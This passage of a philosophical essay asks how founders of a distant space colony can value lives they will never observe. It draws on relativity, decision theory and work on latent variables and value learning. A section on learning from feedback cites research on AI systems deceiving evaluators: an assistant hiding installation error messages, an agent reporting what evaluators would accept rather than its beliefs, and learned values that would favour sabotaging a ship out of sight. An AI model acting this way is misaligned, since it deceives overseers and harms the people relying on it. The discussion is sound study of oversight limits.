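Founders can accept this circle without contradicting themselves. They can hold that only experiences have value and use physics to work out where the experiences are, just as a doctor can believe that only felt pain matters and still use a model of the body to judge whether an unconscious patient is in pain. But they still need latent variables, and have only picked out which ones matter. They also lose the main advantage of valuing only one's own data, which is that the goal keeps its meaning when physical theory changes. Founders who value the colonists' data have to be able to find the colonists in each new theory.

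### Facts that all observers together would miss

Even a complete record of what every observer sees would leave some facts about the universe open. *Observationally Indistinguishable Space-Times* (Malament 1977) shows how this can happen in general relativity. A spacetime is the whole history of a possible universe, with all its places and times. The past of an event is everything from which a slower-than-light signal could reach it. Malament calls a spacetime *M* weakly observationally indistinguishable from *M*′ if, for every event in *M*, there is an event in *M*′ whose past has exactly the same geometry. The definition requires a match in only one direction, because what people in *M* can work out does not depend on what people in *M*′ can work out. Malament also discusses two stricter versions that require a match in both directions. One of them, from the philosopher Clark Glymour,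 allows for observers who live forever.

Event horizons make such cases easy to construct. Malament describes a universe with one dimension of space, which expands so fast that even an immortal observer only ever sees a stretch 2π units wide. No observer can see far enough to find out whether space is an endless line or a loop 2π units around.

Malament suspected that nearly every spacetime has a rival of this kind, and Manchak (2009) proved it in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?* The theorem covers every spacetime except those in which somebody could observe the whole of history from a single event, which would require a form of time travel. Local conditions, such as Einstein's equation, depend only on what small regions are like. Whatever local conditions the original spacetime satisfies, there is a rival with a different overall structure that satisfies them too, and nobody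 in the original can tell which of the two they inhabit.

The proof builds the rival spacetime from infinitely many copies of the original. We choose a sequence of events whose pasts together cover the whole original, and assign one copy to each event. In each of these copies we cut slits outside the chosen event's past, which is possible because no single past covers the whole spacetime. We join the edges of these slits to matching slits in spare copies, linking all the copies in a chain. Each chosen past is left intact in its own copy, so every observer in the original has a counterpart in the chain with exactly the same data.

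Malament extends the definition so that matter has to match as well as geometry, and argues that the same kind of construction still works, so adding stars and people does not help observers tell the universes apart. As Manchak (2025) puts it in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It*, the pooled data of all possible observers would not settle which universe they were in. *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe* (2026) uses the theorems to argue that any universe with a beginning is weakly indistinguishable from one without.

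### Whether the number of copies matters

Many of the differences between the rival universes have no obvious moral importance. It is hard to see why a colonist's life would be better in a universe shaped like a loop. But the rivals can also differ in how many people they contain. *Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes* (Norton, 2011) describes a universe with one copy of everything an observer can see and another with 27 copies. If the observer's surroundings include a flourishing colony worth 100 units, and each copy counts in full, the colonies are worth 100 units in the first universe and 2,700 in the second. The two universes therefore differ in value, although everyone in them sees the same things.

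Someone who values only observations could reply that 27 identical histories are a single history and should be counted once. On that view, 27 people suffering the same agony would be no worse than one person suffering it. I don't think that makes their suffering any less bad, because each of them is in pain whether or not the others exist.

The copies would probably not change the launch decision. If the founders' counterparts in every copy reason alike, they all launch or all stay at home, so costs and benefits both grow by a factor of 27. Launching is worth 540 instead of 20, and both are positive. The average quality of life stays the same.

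Strangers who are not copies could make a difference. In Malament's original sketch, the pasts are strung in a row, as on a clothesline, and almost anything can fill the space between them, including populations unlike any in the original. Founders who want the average life to go well would need to know how those people live, but they could not learn this from their own observations or those of anyone in contact with them.

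Norton finds it irresistible to infer that there are no copies or hidden populations, since nobody has ever seen any, but cannot say what justifies the inference. Quantum theory gives a radioactive atom a 50 percent chance of decaying in each half-life, so we can be 99.9 percent sure that it will have decayed after ten. But general relativity assigns no such probabilities to different universes. A rule that whatever has always been so will always be so would exclude anything new, including a future collapse of the universe.

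Simplicity counts against the copies, but Norton regards it as a fallible rule of thumb and notes that physicists also appeal to the opposite idea. They reject universes that stop short when they could continue, because they see no reason for them to stop, which is also a reason to expect copies. Norton does not think assigning prior probabilities helps, because the priors would rest on the same principles. That doubt applies to the program-length weights that made the ship's deletion so improbable.

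The founders' belief in the colonists is still better supported than a belief about copies, because the ship's persistence depends on local laws, while the number of copies depends on the structure of the whole universe. Norton accepts ordinary inductions about local laws, such as the conservation of electric charge, and Manchak's rival spacetimes obey the same local laws as the original.

Some philosophers and mathematicians have tried to narrow the range of possible universes. Fano and Cinti (2021), in *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene!*, argue that Manchak's rivals are not physically reasonable, even though every small region of them is like a region of the original, and propose a condition that excludes them. Lesourd (2021), in *Observations and predictions from past lightcones*, proves that observers' pasts do fix the whole spacetime in certain cases, provided that space is finite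 and the rival has no holes or time loops. But the proof also excludes a kind of endless light ray that occurs in Malament's rapidly expanding universes. A version for universes with a cosmological constant assumes empty space and a distant past unlike the one our data support.

*On Under-determination in cosmology* (2014) raises the same doubts as Norton and examines whether the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales, could justify inferences about regions we can't observe. Manchak objects that relying on this principle means extrapolating from the tiny fraction of the universe we can observe.

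### Value with nobody there

All these proposals assume that value needs an observer, actual or possible. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". G. E. Moore replied in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903) by imagining two worlds. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other is a heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore thought the beautiful world's existence would still be better, and that we would have a duty to bring it about if we could achieve nothing better.

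The example is less decisive than it looks, because we judge the two worlds by picturing them and may be responding to the pictures. Moore also gives unseen beauty a modest place. He thinks the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it, and in a later chapter, *The Ideal*, he says that certain states of consciousness, such as affection and the enjoyment of beauty, are by far the most valuable things we know. Founders who agreed with Moore would still care mainly about the colonists.

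A defender of hypothetical visitors can accept Moore's verdict, since a visitor would prefer the mountains to the filth. An ecosystem without minds is a harder case. Suppose the founders can send a capsule of bacteria that would spread through a dark ocean under the ice of a barren planet and live there for billions of years, without ever giving rise to anything that feels. If value needs an actual observer, the capsule is a waste of money. A hypothetical visitor would see only darkness, or the bacteria if they brought a microscope, but seeing bacteria is a reason to send the capsule only if living things are worth having there in the first place. Founders who would pay for the capsule value the bacteria themselves, so their utility must depend on the bacteria and not on what anyone would see.

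## Utility that rests on the unobserved parts of a model

Founders who would pay to seed a dark ocean with bacteria have a utility function whose inputs are latent variables, because nobody will ever see whether the bacteria live. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values in general are mostly like this. The essay describes an agent whose world-model consists of variables linked by cause and effect, most of them unobserved. The agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

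E[*U*(*X*) | do(*a*)],

where *X* stands for all the variables in the model, and "do" means that the agent brings *a* about instead of merely learning that it happened. E is the expected value according to the model.

The agent needs this expected value to make its choice, but it never needs to learn the true value of *U*(*X*), which can be very different. Wentworth imagines someone ranking possible worlds by looking at photographs. In one world a genocide is taking place that none of the photographs show, so the person ranks it equal to a similar world without the genocide, even though they would prefer the second world. More photographs would not always help, because people who are miserable may still smile in them.

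### The launch calculation in more detail

The founders' original calculation gave every outcome except a flourishing colony a value of zero, before subtracting the value of the resources used. A fuller model should allow for a miserable colony. Let one unit be the welfare of a million good lives, and suppose the ship uses resources that could have supported ten million good lives at home. The founders think the ship has a 75 percent chance of arriving. If it arrives, the colony has a 50 percent chance of becoming established. If the colony becomes established, it has an 80 percent chance of flourishing and a 20 percent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny.

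| Outcome | Probability | Colonists' welfare | Welfare minus cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ship is lost on the way | 0.25 | 0 | −10 | −2.5 |
| The ship arrives but the colony fails | 0.375 | 0 | −10 | −3.75 |
| The colony becomes a tyranny | 0.075 | −50 | −60 | −4.5 |
| The colony flourishes | 0.30 | 100 | 90 | 27 |

The contributions add up to 16.25, so launching is still better than staying. For the ship bound for the galaxy 10 billion light years away, people at home might see an early accident, but they could never tell the last three outcomes apart.

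### Two planners

Suppose two planners both accept this table. The first counts only lives that people at home will eventually be able to see, and the second counts every life. The first planner cares about real people and so gives no value to recorded greetings or rewired panels, but also gives none to a life whose light never reaches home.

The first planner's total for the farther ship is −10, and the second's is 16.25. More generally, the first planner finds value only within the return limit, which contains an eighth of the affectable volume.

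The first planner actually counts less than an eighth, because colonies inside the limit also go out of contact. Suppose ships at nearly the speed of light settle every galaxy within reach, and each colony lasts a trillion years. People at home could see about 47 billion years of a colony's history if it were 1 billion light years away, 14.3 billion years if it were 5 billion light years away, and nothing if it were beyond the limit. The average over the whole affectable volume is about 1.2 billion years per colony, or roughly 0.1 percent of its history.

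The first planner would therefore make strange choices about the nearer colony. One plan spreads 100 units of welfare evenly over a trillion years, so only about 1.4 units fall in the years visible from home. Another gives the colonists 3 units in the visible years and then lets them die out, and the first planner prefers it.

The second planner can guard against wishful thinking about places nobody can check by lowering the probabilities. If the chances of a flourishing colony and of a tyranny were both halved, launching would still be worth about 3 units. The first planner might defend the rule as a similar precaution, but ignoring the colonists altogether is a much larger adjustment than doubt about the model justifies.

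### Mistakes that nobody can correct

The second planner takes a risk. If the chance that an established colony turns into a tyranny were 60 percent instead of 20, launching would have an expected utility of −6.25. The break-even chance is about 49 percent. A planner who misjudged the chance of tyranny and sent ships to thousands of distant galaxies would repeat the mistake with each one, and would never learn of it from any of the colonies.

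Trial colonies could help, but only if they are close to home. If the planner waited for news of a landing 5 billion light years away, 94 percent of the galaxies now reachable would become unreachable. Waiting for news from 1 billion light years away would lose about 32 percent. News of a landing 10 million light years away could arrive in 20 million years, and waiting for it would lose only about 0.4 percent. The planner could learn from such a trial how settlers tend to govern themselves, but not how a colony fares after a billion years or what is wrong with one particular distant planet.

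How far such mistakes spread depends on how strongly a colony's future depends on its past. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that tracks hidden states with an imperfect model and uses the result to infer what people value. Under certain conditions, the expected error in its beliefs after *t* steps is at most

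*c* × (1 − *α*^*t*) / (1 − *α*),

where *c* grows with the errors in the model and *α* must be less than 1. If no informative signals arrive, *α* is 1 − *κ*, where *κ* measures how much the next-step prospects of any two hidden states overlap, taking the pair that overlaps least. When *κ* is large, the system soon forgets its past, and old errors fade.

Extinction makes *κ* tiny, because an extinct colony stays extinct. If a thriving colony has a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in a given century, its prospects for that century overlap with those of an extinct colony by only one part in a million. The bound then levels off at no less than a million times *c*. Since a probability can't be off by more than 1, the bound is useless unless the model is almost perfect. The planner's errors won't necessarily grow, but the result doesn't rule it out.

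### What the variables stand for

A latent variable may refer to nothing, as with the happiness of ghosts. Wentworth calls it a "type error" to ask whether values are satisfied outside the model that defines them. If a ship is wrecked, by contrast, the number of living colonists is zero, which the utility function can score like any other number.

If ghosts appear in only one term of a utility function that is a sum, founders who stop believing in ghosts can drop that term and keep the others. Revising the function is harder if the other terms depend on that one. Suppose a founder thinks a life goes well only if it pleases the spirits of the ancestors. If the founder stops believing in spirits, the function gives happy and miserable colonists the same value, and the founder has to work out what made lives good. Founders who rely on the ordinary idea of a person are in a better position, because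 they have used it successfully with the crew. A new physical theory could still force them to redefine it.

Other people have the different problem of finding out what the founders value. Nothing the founders do can show how much they value strangers they cannot reach, and their behaviour towards the colonists shows only the product of how much they value a flourishing colony and how likely they think it is. In the simpler version without a tyranny, founders will give up as much as 30 units for the ship whether they value a flourishing colony at 100 units and give it a 30 percent chance, or value it at 50 units and give it a 60 percent chance. We could normally tell these founders apart by offering them bets on the colony's success, but nobody at home could ever settle such a bet.

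The online post *how path dependent are human values* identifies the variables that make this so hard as those with no causal effect on anything we can observe. For people at home, the colonists' later lives are such variables, even though the founders help cause them.

### When two models predict the same things

A computer could learn the founders' world-model from data, but the learned model could predict well and still have the wrong internal variables. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example.

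Shaw and colleagues construct two models of a machine that has three hidden positions in a row. An agent can "sense", which leaves the machine where it is, or "reset", which sends it to the left end. Both actions give a reading of 1 if the machine was already at the left end and 0 otherwise. The agent can also "float", which moves the machine at random and always gives a reading of 0. The middle and right positions therefore produce identical readings. The two models differ in how floating works.

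| Starting from the left end | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being at the left end after one float | 40% | 40% |
| The same after two floats | 41% | 41% |
| The same after three floats | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Chance of being in the middle after one float | 50% | 7% |
| Chance of being at the right end after one float | 10% | 53% |

The two models agree on every reading for any sequence of actions. If the middle position is worth 100 units and the others nothing, one float is worth 50 units in the first model and 7 in the second. The values still differ if we swap the names of the two positions in the second model, in case only the labels differ. The second value is then 53, and we couldn't determine from any reading which value is right.

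This also happens in practice. In experiments by Shaw and colleagues, a standard learning method repeatedly settled on models that predicted the readings correctly but had the wrong hidden workings. They also found that it can be worthwhile to attach goals to hidden states that can be learned. They wanted a planner to steer toward the middle of a hallway where the readings were ambiguous. When they rewarded it for readings, it kept resetting needlessly, because being lost produced the same mixture of readings as being in the middle. When they rewarded it for the inferred position, it behaved correctly once its model was accurate enough.

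Thriving and ruined colonies beyond the return limit look the same from home, so a model trained only to predict what people at home will see can do so without distinguishing them. The founders can get around this by using data from places where the difference is visible, such as earlier settlements near home, and assuming that the same laws hold for the distant colony.

Asking the learned model about the colonists may not help, because it could learn to give answers that people find convincing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for AI systems and points out that a variable is latent only relative to some agent. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. The colonists' lives are latent for people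 at home but not for the colonists themselves, and no telescope could ever let people at home observe them.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. An agent that reports its beliefs and one that predicts what evaluators would accept as true can give the same answers throughout training. They may later differ on questions the evaluators cannot check, which include every question about the farther colony's history.

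### Whether a planner can learn to pursue an unobservable reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, and it usually perceives each reward as it arrives. Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* drops the requirement that the agent perceive its rewards. For example, Alice, who lives in Dominica, gives money to prevent malaria in Africa and may never see the result, but someone could measure it.

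Learning can fail, however, when nobody can measure the reward. Kosoy describes an agent that has two theories about which action is rewarded and makes the same observations whatever it does. Suppose one action earns 1 and the other earns 0, and the agent thinks the theories are equally likely. It then expects half the available reward from any policy, while an agent that knew the right theory would get all of it. The agent can't close this gap through experience, because its observations don't help it tell which theory is right.

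To exclude such cases, Kosoy assigns rewards to "instrumental states". An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of all the agent's future observations for every way it might act, so two situations with the same probabilities are the same state. The reward function must also be continuous, and the reward of a random mixture of states must be the average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that a reward function meets these conditions if and only if the agent could carry out an experiment that is certain to end and whose average result equals the reward of the state the agent was in when the experiment began.

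We can apply this test to the farther colony, with the people at home as the agent and dark energy assumed constant. After landing day, "the colonists thrive" and "the colonists are dead" give the same probabilities for everything people at home will ever observe. The two are therefore one instrumental state with one reward, and a utility function that scores them differently fails the test. A utility function that values how the nearer colony fares can pass, up to the last moment whose light will reach home, because people at home can learn how those colonists are doing by waiting for the light.

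Doubt about dark energy would let the reward function value the farther colony, but that value would depend on the chance of seeing the colony. If there is a 10 percent chance that light from the colony will one day reach home, thriving and ruined colonies are different instrumental states. The reward function could then give a thriving colony its full 100 units by assigning 1,000 units to a visible thriving colony. If a new survey raised the chance to 40 percent, the same function would value a thriving colony at 400 units, although nothing about the colonists had changed.

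The founders can fail the test and still be rational. Kosoy notes that replacing an unobservable reward with its expected value, given what the agent has seen, leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged. But the agent loses any guarantee that it will learn to do nearly as well as an agent that knew the truth from the start.

Kosoy weighs this loss in a case much like the colony. A bodyguard robot may have to block a bullet with its own body, after which it will observe nothing. If everything after its destruction counts as one state, the robot's utility cannot depend on whether the person it protected survives. Allowing unobservable rewards would solve this easily, but Kosoy considers giving up the guarantee a serious loss. Kosoy also suggests letting the robot consult an outside adviser, which might still allow a provable guarantee. In the colony case, the planner survives but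 stops hearing from the people it wants to protect, and an adviser at home would never hear from them either.

Some computer scientists handle unobservable rewards by assuming the worst about them. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that can go up to find gold, right to find a snake, or left to find something it can never observe. The unseen result might be a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent treats it as another snake and takes the gold. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" when any policy might be the best one, for example when the agent can never observe any rewards.

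A planner who followed this rule would treat every launch beyond the return limit as certain to produce a tyranny, worth −60, and would never send a ship there. The rule makes sense for an agent that knows nothing about what lies to the left, but the founders know a good deal about people, ships and planets, so they have no reason to treat a 7.5 percent chance of tyranny as a certainty.

### Learning the founders' values from feedback

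Suppose the founders train an AI system to plan launches, telling it which of two results they prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask how much such feedback can reveal when people see only part of what happened. They assume that people score what they see by averaging the values of the histories that could have produced it, weighted by how likely they think each history is.

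For a simple case, ignore the cost of the ship and the risk of tyranny. The founders see only silence, think there is a 30 percent chance that the colony is thriving and a 70 percent chance that it is dead, and rate the silence at 30 units. The system then knows only that

0.3 × *g* + 0.7 × *d* = 30,

where *g* is the value of a thriving colony and *d* the value of a dead one. The founders' true values are 100 and 0. But 30 and 30 fit equally well, and so do −40 and 60, which would give the system a reason to sabotage the ship once it was out of sight.

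Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even unlimited comparisons determine the value of each history only up to a constant and what they call the ambiguity, every change in values that leaves all the averages the same. In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and may hide error messages. After a successful installation, users see the same result whether or not the assistant hid messages, so their feedback cannot show how much they mind the hiding.

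A second rating can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the founders also give 60 units to the silence that follows a better ship, which they think had a 60 percent chance of success. The 30-unit gap between the two ratings equals 0.3 × (*g* − *d*), so the system can work out that a thriving colony is worth 100 units more than a dead one, without anyone hearing from either colony.

This works only if the system knows what the founders believe. If they really thought the better ship had a 50 percent chance, they would rate it at 50, and a system that assumed 60 percent would infer a difference of 67 units instead of 100. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values if there is no ambiguity. They also tested learning in four simulated cases. Ignoring the limits on what people saw led to the wrong policy every time, while accounting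 for them led to the best policy in three cases. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained.

People may also judge histories by just a few features, which reduces the amount of feedback needed. In an example from *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), an imaginary evaluator, Alice, cares about four features, and her feedback on four suitable stories is enough to determine how much she values each one. Three stories would give only three equations for four unknowns. The founders could reveal how much they care about hunger or freedom by judging lives close to home. The system could then apply those values to the colonists, but it would have to assume that the founders care as much about a colonist's freedom as a neighbour's.

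### Utility without complete worlds

So far, utility has been a function of all the variables in a model, or of complete outcomes. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski argues that an agent can instead attach utility directly to events, meaning anything it can think about and assign a probability to, such as "the colony flourishes". Demski takes this idea from the decision theory developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. The philosopher John Broome calls their theory "radically different" from Leonard Savage's better-known one, in which an action assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world.

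The values of events have to fit together. If *A* and *B* cannot both happen, the value of "*A* or *B*" must be

*U*(*A* or *B*) = [P(*A*) × *U*(*A*) + P(*B*) × *U*(*B*)] / [P(*A*) + P(*B*)].

The event "the colony takes hold" includes both flourishing and tyranny. After costs, its value is (0.3 × 90 − 0.075 × 60) / 0.375, or 60 units. The founders can divide flourishing further, for example into equally likely large colonies worth 110 and small ones worth 70, and its value stays at 90. They can keep adding detail without reaching a complete description of the galaxy, and Demski's approach does not require that one exists.

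This suits the founders, because nobody could describe every atom of the colony or know whether space is an endless line or a loop. Founders who care only about the colonists can ignore the shape of space unless it affects the colonists' lives. Those who care about the average life in the universe still have to assign probabilities to how strangers live, but they don't need a complete description of the strangers either.

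Demski's approach also allows for values that no finite history could settle. Suppose founders give 100 units to a colony that lasts forever and nothing to one that ever dies out. However long the colony has lasted, it might die out the next day, so no computer could work out the score by reading the colony's history. The founders can still assign a probability to the colony lasting forever and use it to make decisions. Demski's own example is a button that someone may put off pressing each day but must press eventually.

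A reviewer commenting below the essay objects that the probability may be impossible to compute. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button if and when the program finishes. We can simulate any given day, but no method can calculate the probability that the person ever presses the button. Demski later acknowledged that he had conflated separate points, and that attaching utility to events does not depend on the argument about computability.

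The same review points out that Demski does not specify the language in which an agent describes events, or how the agent should revise the values it assigns to them as it learns. The founders can assign 90 units to "the colony flourishes" only because their model already contains colonists and some idea of what flourishing is.

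## Carrying the value over into a new world-model

If physicists replace the present model of the world with one built from different parts, founders who value the colonists will have to work out what in the new model corresponds to them. De Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis and gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms, but atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics. The pointers problem is the problem of saying what in the world a value's variables stand for. People can leave it unsolved while they keep one model, but not when they change models.

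### Matching two models by their structure

De Blanc proposes a method for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. For each action *x*, a transition matrix T*ˣ* gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. An output matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Every column of these matrices is a probability distribution.

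The method is to find two maps between an old model (subscript 0) and a new one (subscript 1). The map *φ* turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and *ψ* turns each old state into a distribution over new ones. With good maps, we can predict what an action does in the new model by translating the state into the old model, taking the action there and translating the result back. The same procedure should work in the other direction, and the two models should predict the same observations.

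The method measures mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *pᵢ* × log₂(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*),

which is 0 when *q* matches *p* and infinite when *q* rules out something that *p* allows. For two matrices, we add up the divergences of the columns. The method then chooses the *φ* and *ψ* that minimise

Σ*ₓ* [D(T₁*ˣ* ‖ *ψ*T₀*ˣφ*) + D(T₀*ˣ* ‖ *φ*T₁*ˣψ*)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀*φ*) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁*ψ*).

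The last two terms follow de Blanc's verbal description because the paper's printed formula multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes. Once we have *φ*, a new state's value is the average value of the old states it maps to, weighted by the probabilities in *φ*.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. A program started from random maps and improved them until it could find no better ones nearby. Different starts led to different results, but the best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one and split the new middle location about evenly between the two old inner ones. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other location had 0, which is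 what most people would expect.

The agent in the corridor can see when it has reached its goal, but people at home can never see whether the farther colony thrives. The method's observation terms therefore provide much less information in their case.

### Two fates that look the same from home

Suppose the old model has three states: "home", before the ship leaves, and "thrives" and "dies", the colony's two possible fates. People at home receive signals from the ship only in the first state. Once the colony is thriving or dead, it stays that way. A thriving colony is worth 100 units, and the other two states are worth nothing. We can ignore the cost of the ship.

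The founders can stay, launch a sound ship, or launch a leaky one. The sound ship always leads to a thriving colony, and the leaky one always leads to a dead colony. This is the transition matrix for the sound ship.

| To | From home | From thrives | From dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrives | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dies | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the leaky ship, the first column is 0, 0, 1 instead. Staying put leaves every state as it is.

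Suppose the new model also has two silent states, *X* and *Y*, and that the sound ship leads to *X* and the leaky ship to *Y*. Since all these states are silent, the observations fit equally well whether we match *X* with "thrives" or with "dies", but the transitions do not. If we match *X* with "dies" and *Y* with "thrives", launching the sound ship in the old model leads to "thrives", which translates back as *Y*. The new model assigns probability 1 to the ship reaching *X*, so the mismatch is infinite. The method therefore matches *X* with "thrives" and gives it 100 units, although nobody at home will ever see a difference between *X* and *Y*.

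The match becomes less secure when chance decides a ship's fate. Suppose there is only one kind of ship, and both models give each fate a 50 percent chance.

| To | From home | From thrives | From dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrives | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Dies | ½ | 0 | 1 |

If we exchange the last two rows and the last two columns, neither this matrix nor the output matrix changes. Matching *X* with "thrives" and matching it with "dies" therefore both give a mismatch of 0, and no other maps do. De Blanc requires the maps to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states, so the method cannot choose between the two. A program that searches from a random start may well give 100 units to a dead colony and nothing to a thriving one.

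At first this does no harm, because a launch is worth 50 units either way. It does harm when the founders get an option the old model did not include. Suppose engineers invent a water filter that raises the chance of a thriving colony to 60 percent. With the inverted values, a launch with the filter is worth only 40 units, so the founders leave the filter behind. If both models had included the filter from the start, the transitions would have determined the match.

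The same error can occur without an even chance if the odds change. Suppose the old model gave the colony a 30 percent chance of thriving, and the new physics correctly raises this to 70 percent. Matching the old "thrives" state with the new thriving state produces a mismatch in probability, while matching it with the new dead state produces none, because the colony now has a 30 percent chance of being dead. The method therefore always inverts the values in this case, because it treats the improved odds as a swap of labels.

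Adding a second ship does not always prevent this. If the chances for two ships rise from 30 and 60 percent to 70 and 80 percent, the inverted match still fits better than the correct one, with a mismatch of 1.03 bits against 1.26, even though the second ship has the higher chance both before and after.

The new model might also have just one silent state, "gone", because whoever built it kept only what helps predict observations. Both ships then have the same transition matrix.

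| To | From home | From gone |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 |
| Gone | 1 | 1 |

Let *q* be the probability with which *φ* translates "gone" as "thrives". Adding up the mismatches for the sound ship, the leaky ship and staying put gives

−4 log₂ *q* − 4 log₂(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *q* is ½. The best *φ* is therefore as follows.

| Old state | From home | From gone |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 1 | 0 |
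| Thrives | 0 | ½ |
| Dies | 0 | ½ |

"Gone" is worth 50 units, so both launches score 50, whereas the old model scored them 100 and 0. If the leaky ship were even slightly cheaper, the founders would send it.

The average need not reflect what the founders believe, either. If they have a single ship with a 30 percent chance of success, they should value "gone" at 30 units, but the method gives 46. It adds up the mismatches for all states and actions, regardless of how likely each one is. In an early online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter complained that the paper never explains why it uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The choice matters because adding up the plain differences between probabilities would give exactly 30. Another commenter thought it was too early to look for a specific algorithm when choosing a new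 model raises so many unsolved philosophical problems. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it becomes impractical for large models.

The founders can detect a merger by translating a state into the new model and back again. In the corridor test, each inner location came back as itself about 85 percent of the time. With the merged model, a thriving colony comes back as thriving only half the time, which should warn the founders that they have lost something they care about. But this check cannot detect inverted values, because translating back undoes the swap made by the first translation, and every state comes back as itself.

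### Why a good predictor might merge them

We can expect a model to merge states whenever people reward it only for predicting well with few states. *Computational Mechanics* (1999) considers processes that an observer watches without intervening. It groups all pasts that lead to the same predictions and proves that these groups, called causal states, form the smallest model that predicts as accurately as possible.

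Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study the version for agents that act. Their minimal predictive states are the same as Kosoy's instrumental states, in which two situations count as one if they give the same predictions however the agent acts. They prove that merging all states that behave alike, in any model whose states contain only information from the past, always produces these minimal states. For the farther colony, this merges "thrives" and "dies" into a single state.

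This is an advantage for some purposes. Rosas and colleagues want to test AI systems in simulated worlds, and they point out that a simulation for testing a robot can leave out parts of the planet the robot cannot reach. The testers lose nothing, because they only want to know how the robot behaves, but the founders care about what happens in the parts left out.

A model can merge even more states if it only has to predict what happens under the agent's actual habits. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hidden coin that an agent can either flip again or leave alone, with a noisy reading after each step. An agent that can leave the coin alone indefinitely can reach infinitely many degrees of confidence about which side is up. If it always flips again after one or two steps, a finite number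 of states is enough. Similarly, if people at home never pointed a telescope at the nearer colony, a model of their routine could merge that colony's possible fates too, even though a telescope would show the difference.

The founders can keep the model from merging the two fates by requiring it to predict more than their own observations. Rosas and colleagues allow a model's predicted outcomes to include a reward as well as an observation. If the founders count the colonists' welfare as part of the outcome, the two fates have different outcomes and remain separate states. But the model cannot learn about that welfare by watching the colony, so the founders must supply a rule for it, based on people they can observe.

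A translation test could also help them reject an unsuitable model. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a model can stand in for a person's own way of thinking if a linear map turns its features into the features that person cares about, and the result fits the person's beliefs about what they observe. The merged model fails this test because no map, linear or not, can turn the single state "gone" into two different levels of welfare.

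### Which variables are sure to carry over

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the worry behind all these cases, that two models can make the same predictions but have completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a latent variable is sure to survive a change of model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

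- Mediation: once we know the variable, *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out the variable from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions. We can work out the temperature from either region, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about one region from the motion of the molecules in the other.

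Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, then any variable of Bob's that satisfies mediation determines it. Bob's variable must account for everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common, and this includes Alice's variable, since it can be worked out from either of them. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent variable, and Alice's variable would have to be recoverable from either one.

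The result still holds approximately when the two conditions hold only approximately. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, so knowing one majority leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits.

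For the nearer colony, *X*₁ and *X*₂ could be broadcasts sent from two towns during the years visible from home. If each broadcast shows whether the colony is thriving, and the broadcasts have nothing else in common, then whether the colony is thriving is a natural latent. A new theory that predicts the same broadcasts and explains why they agree must therefore contain enough information to determine whether the colony was thriving when it sent them.

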